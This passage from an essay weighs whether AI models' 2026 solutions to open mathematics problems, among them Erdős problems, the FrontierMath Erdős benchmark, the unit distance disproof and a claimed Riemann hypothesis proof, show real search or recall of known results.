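The risk of recall makes successes on obscure open problems weaker evidence for the 2021 claim, just as contamination does for contest scores. In the invented two-model example, a success raised a 50% belief in the claim to 80% if the problem was unseen, but only to 52% if it was contaminated. Eight of Aletheia's 13 good answers were already in print. If those eight count as contaminated and the other five as unseen, a success picked at random from the 13 would raise the belief to about 63%, the weighted average of the two figures. Even 63% is too high, because the five new solutions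 were not very hard.

### Old steps in new results

A model may also prove something new using a step taken from an earlier paper. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by its model Astra. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that mathematicians complained that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit.

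One of the two results improves the best known limit on how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, was impressed by the result. But the first innovation claimed in OpenAI's paper was a step that Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. A web search for the three main terms brought up the 2016 paper first. Miller is sure that the model had trained on it, and suggests that a model may absorb the literature so thoroughly that it can no longer trace ideas to their sources. The similar passages in the two papers make this plausible, though a model could also reach a natural step independently.

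The other result settles a well-known question about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Its key step combines ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, both co-written by Andreas Thom, who still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Like much human research, the proof involves both recall and search, because the ideas were already published but someone had to see that they fitted together. To judge how much searching the model did, an expert has to separate the borrowed steps from the rest, which takes far longer than checking that the proof is correct.

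### The release of October 2026

OpenAI published a much larger set on 6 October 2026, with 722 papers on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, none because of prior publication. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it has set up procedures for revising the papers and their citations, which suggests that it expects people to find missing references.

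It is still unclear whether any of the other results were already in print. An overlooked solution is unlikely for the most famous problems, because many specialists follow them closely, but quite possible for the less famous ones. Google DeepMind's team found that checking the literature was the slowest part of its work, even with far fewer answers to examine, and checking 722 papers will take much longer. The Lean proofs that accompany many of the results don't help, because a proof published decades ago would also pass Lean's check.

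The release also contains little that would help outsiders tell whether the model remembered a proof or derived it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, nobody outside the company can check whether the model opened an earlier paper or mentioned one in its working.

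## What the open problems solved by AI show

The open problems that AI solved in 2026 are useful evidence about the 2021 claim only if people can work out where the key steps came from and how many other attempts failed.

### What the announcements leave out

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said that most evidence about AI and research mathematics does not come from controlled experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom list the four weaknesses of this evidence that he described. People announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what the computing cost. Mathematically skilled users may have steered the model. Part of the solution may already have been in the literature.

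Announcements of solved problems leave out the failed attempts, which readers need to judge how reliably the models solve such problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of attempts at Erdős problems in which the models of that period succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would still produce 10 to 20 successes to announce.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that experts also need time to judge how new a solution is, because even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. Bloom thinks many of the Erdős problems that AI solved needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. People had forgotten these problems until his website listed them. He makes an exception for problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers.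 He calls their solution a watershed.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős to remedy these weaknesses. In August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his site, looking for the hardest and most interesting. A solution to any of them by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by then (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

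A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and works without human help or internet access. It can run programs and consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, all from 2022 or earlier.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The requirement to use Lean probably lowers the scores. The AI proof about unit distances was 18 pages in ordinary language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

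Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more conjectures.

| Problem | Question, simplified | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If no two groups chosen from n whole numbers have the same total, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network that is as close as you like to two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
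| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from n numbers always involve many more than log n different primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can the most links a network of n points can have without containing some two-colourable pattern grow like any fractional power of n from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

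Epoch AI also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and every attempt failed. Including the attempts in the table, about 7% succeeded. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success, the odds against all six attempts at problem 74 succeeding would have been millions to one. So success depended mostly on the problem, and trying again rarely helped with the others.

Differences among the repeated solutions are also evidence against recall, since a model recalling a stored proof would probably give the same one each time. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs for problem 74 and three among the four proofs for problem 126, though the two disproofs for problem 1 were essentially the same. The answer to problem 74 was also the opposite of what Erdős and his co-authors had suspected. But a problem with three short solutions may have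 been easier than anyone thought.

All five models had the same library, but four of them failed on problems that GPT-6 Astra solved every time, so wider reading is unlikely to explain its lead. It may have searched better or just been better at writing Lean.

The public list of solutions to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark showed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. The list includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so this count isn't a model's score. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release that month.

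### A short proof after 60 years

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture is that a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n / 2 links contains every tree with k points, as long as n is at least k. When k is 3, the only tree is a path through three points. A network with ten points and six links must contain such a path, because some point must have at least two links.

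GPT-6 Astra's proof counts one collection of things in two ways. Put the n points in any order, and pick a later point that has a link to the one at the front. If the network has m links, there are exactly 2m × (n − 1)! ways to do this. The model showed by induction that if the network does not contain the tree, there are at most (k − 2) × n! ways. Dividing both numbers by (n − 1)! gives

2m ≤ (k − 2)n,

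so a network without the tree has at most (k − 2)n / 2 links.

Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It counts something in two ways, a standard technique that mathematicians could have used in 1962, but they hadn't found the right thing to count. Finding it takes more than a list of techniques, so this proof is better evidence of search than one that mainly applies a powerful theorem. But experts have not yet studied the proof closely, and they may find a similar count in an older paper.

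### Liam Price's single prompt

In April 2026, Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years, Erdős problem 1196. He had no advanced training in mathematics and didn't know the problem's history. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the model produced the solution from one prompt.

The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The primes are one example. Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding up

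1 / (a × log a)

for all its members a, where log is the natural logarithm. The primes have the highest possible score, about 1.64, as Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University proved in 2022. Problem 1196 was to show that the highest possible score drops to 1 as the smallest member of the set gets larger and larger.

In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) develop the model's method, which uses a random walk through the whole numbers.

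1. Start at a large number and keep dividing by randomly chosen prime powers. From a number n, the chance of dividing by any particular power of a prime p is log p / log n. From 12, the walk goes to 6 or 3 with a chance of 28% each and to 4 with a chance of 44%.
2. Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones. The walk can therefore meet at most one member of a primitive set, and the chances of meeting each member add up to at most 1.
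3. With suitable starting points, the chance of meeting a large number a is almost exactly 1 / (a × log a). The score of a set of large numbers is therefore at most slightly above 1.

The chances in step 1 come from a formula that was well known in related parts of mathematics. Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and so "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Alexeev and colleagues, who include Tao, Lichtman and Price, call the method new and think mathematicians had overlooked it since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. They also use it to prove another conjecture from 1966 and give a short proof of Lichtman's theorem.

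GPT-5.4 Pro's solution is probably the clearest example of a new idea by the strict definition, because experts in the field could not find the technique in earlier work, although its parts are old. It also counts against the view that models have only shallow patterns. A learner that stays close to its training examples should start the way the published attempts do, but GPT-5.4 Pro started differently.

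Tao, however, thinks the problem may have been easier than people expected and that they had "some kind of mental block". Lichtman said the model's original write-up was poor, and experts had to work out what it meant. Price also regularly gave Erdős problems to models, so this may be one success among an unknown number of failures.

### Unit distances

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those 12 are one unit away. Some larger distances give even more neighbours. Erdős used this to get n^(1 + c / log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent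 above 1 by a fixed amount.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this. For some fixed δ above 0, there are arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs.

The proof treats each point as a complex number. Adding a number of size 1, such as 3/5 + (4/5)i, moves a point by exactly one unit. To get many pairs of points one unit apart, you need a set of points and many such numbers that usually move a point in the set to another point in the set. The ordinary grid has too few of these numbers, so the model used larger number systems. Larger systems normally have a higher root discriminant, which reduces the number of pairs. The model avoided this by using an infinite class field tower, a sequence of ever larger number systems in which the root discriminant stays below a fixed limit.

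Number theorists have known how to build such towers since the 1960s. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a group of mathematicians' shorter version of the proof, describes their construction as "not the novel part of the argument". Using them for a problem in elementary geometry was much more surprising. The number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), credits AI models with "original ingenious ideas" in a statement that OpenAI included in its announcement.

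The group of mathematicians reports that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex to improve the presentation. This rules out step-by-step guidance during the proof, but OpenAI could still have made other attempts that failed.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later experiment in how a system can find such an argument. A program ran many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, it recorded partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used them to choose the next strategy. Its 22-page draft had the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. If Gemini's training ended before May, the system found this structure by something that looks very much like search. But the surrounding program did part of that search, and the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false when they chose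 the problem.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A formula predicts how many primes lie below x, and the hypothesis implies that the error is never much more than √x. In October 2026, a paper in OpenAI's release proved a weaker limit of roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that limit allows an error of about 10²¹, while the hypothesis allows only about 10¹².

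Leech and colleagues report that the October proof contains a new sieve (a method for counting primes by filtering out other numbers), but that the proof's paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined a proof of this result that didn't also prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The proof of the full hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, found it while working with the company's internal Claude models. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the published proof as 175,187 files of Lean code with about 17 million lines. Rubinstein compiled all of it, checked it with two independently written programs, and found no errors.

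The argument is based on Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar theorem about polynomials. Stepanov made each solution count many times. A polynomial of degree 100 can have up to 100 roots, but only ten if each counts ten times. Mathematicians detect repeated roots with derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivative. Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas in a simpler setting, and he guided the work towards a similar situation for the primes. Claude then proposed a substitute for repeated roots, a long chain of theta lifts (a standard way of turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another). Studying the primes up to X takes about √X lifts. Alpöge picked out this proposal as the step that would most astonish other mathematicians.

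Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old, so the key step again uses known tools in an unexpected way. Experts can't yet say much more about its originality. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with the help of AI models, and his draft of 22 November still relied on 13 statements it did not fully prove.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that until the proof, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was different because people had so often named it in advance as a warning sign. This is a good answer to the worry about unreported failures. A company that tries thousands of problems will probably solve some of them, but that does little to explain why this one was among them.

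Yudkowsky also expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This prediction is narrower than the 2021 claim, which also covered work that is hard to check. It is similar to his remark that a shallow mind might prove the ABC conjecture.

Tao's concern about human guidance applies much more to this proof than to the ones for unit distances or problem 1196, because Alpöge, an expert who had prepared for the problem since his student days, chose the approach. The most famous result is therefore not the best evidence of what a model can find by itself. It does fit Ngo's 2022 guess that a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis without pursuing power in unfriendly ways.

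### Known techniques or new theory

Epoch AI started its other benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 14 problems in January 2026 and had expanded it to 50 by August. Each solution must be something a program can check, such as a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular symmetry. The contributing mathematicians rate in advance how important a solution would be, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". In Epoch AI's first tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could usually solve easier variants with known answers. On the open problems, they sometimes tried to reach an answer by optimisation when a new concept was probably needed, and sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped trying.

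Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* also sets out which solutions should count for less, such as one that relies on an overlooked result or one that comes mostly from a month on a supercomputer. But it would not give a model less credit for adapting known results in new ways, because much mathematical research does the same.

One hope for the benchmark is that it will show when AI starts to develop new theory. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) states that, as of July, even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques. François Charton, an engineer at Axiom Math, told Physics World in May that building theories was "completely out of reach right now". Andrew Wiles, for example, had to develop many new tools to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

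The October results impressed mathematicians more. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits all 372 results with "clever new ideas", although he is unlikely to have studied each one. Roman Sauer gives a more specific account in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). For years he has used a trick that replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. OpenAI's model used this trick, and two papers that build on it, to solve two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative" even though he recognised his own method in them.

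Sauer's example suggests that asking only whether a technique is new can be misleading. The trick was already in the literature, but no published work showed that it would help with these two problems. A system that applies a method that far from its original use has gone well beyond the "mildly outside the dataset" test of 2021. Yudkowsky's argument from subproblems didn't require a new theory either.

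### Search, or wide knowledge and many attempts?

OpenAI's October release is the largest set of results with a known success rate. The model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of all the problems the model tried.

These figures support two different accounts. In the first, the model had a huge number of possible arguments to choose from, and it could find proofs that nobody had written down only by searching in something like Yudkowsky's sense. In the second, the model knows far more mathematics than any person, tries thousands of problems, and solves the few where a known tool from another field happens to work.

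Most of the evidence is against reading "many attempts" as many tries at each problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all the October results came from a single agent and a single prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by testing one candidate after another. In FrontierMath Erdős, repeated attempts at 56 conjectures produced nothing.

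It could also mean one try at each of many problems, and this version is harder to dismiss. If about one open problem in 17 had a solution within easy reach of someone who knew every field, you would expect a 6% success rate. Problem 1196 may have been one of those problems. But the rate doesn't show that the solved problems were easy, since a system that searches well would also fail on most open problems.

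Bloom tried to leave easy and neglected problems out of FrontierMath Erdős, and people and models still solved a quarter of his list within about two months. If models could solve only problems that specialists had overlooked, they should have done very badly on it. They did at first, with a budget of $300 and one attempt. Their results were much better by the end of October, although outsiders don't know how many times OpenAI's model tried those problems.

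Wide knowledge explains why a model has the right tool available, but not how it picks that tool out of thousands. Good learned associations could guide some of these choices, as they could in the olympiad problems. They are a less convincing explanation when the published attempts all took a different approach, as with problem 1196, or when the hard part is thinking of the right quantity to count, as in the Erdős–Sós proof. These two cases support search more clearly than the overall number of solutions does. But both come from mathematics, so they can't show that the same search would work in other subjects.

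What outsiders can check differs from case to case:

| Result | How the model worked | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1196 | One prompt from an amateur | The model's solution, on Bloom's site |
| Unit distances | In one shot, according to the mathematicians who studied the proof | The proof |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Alone, with a fixed budget for the official scores | The code, the success rate, and Lean proofs and full transcripts for some solutions |
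| October release | Almost always one agent and one prompt, according to OpenAI | The papers, many Lean proofs, and prompts for ten results |
| Riemann hypothesis | Together with an expert | The Lean proof |

Only the transcripts from FrontierMath Erdős record the model's full reasoning and every program it ran. A mathematician could check them for dead ends, which would be evidence of search, perhaps starting with the six successful attempts at problem 74. The failed attempts would be just as useful, since they could show whether the model ran out of approaches or kept repeating the same few.
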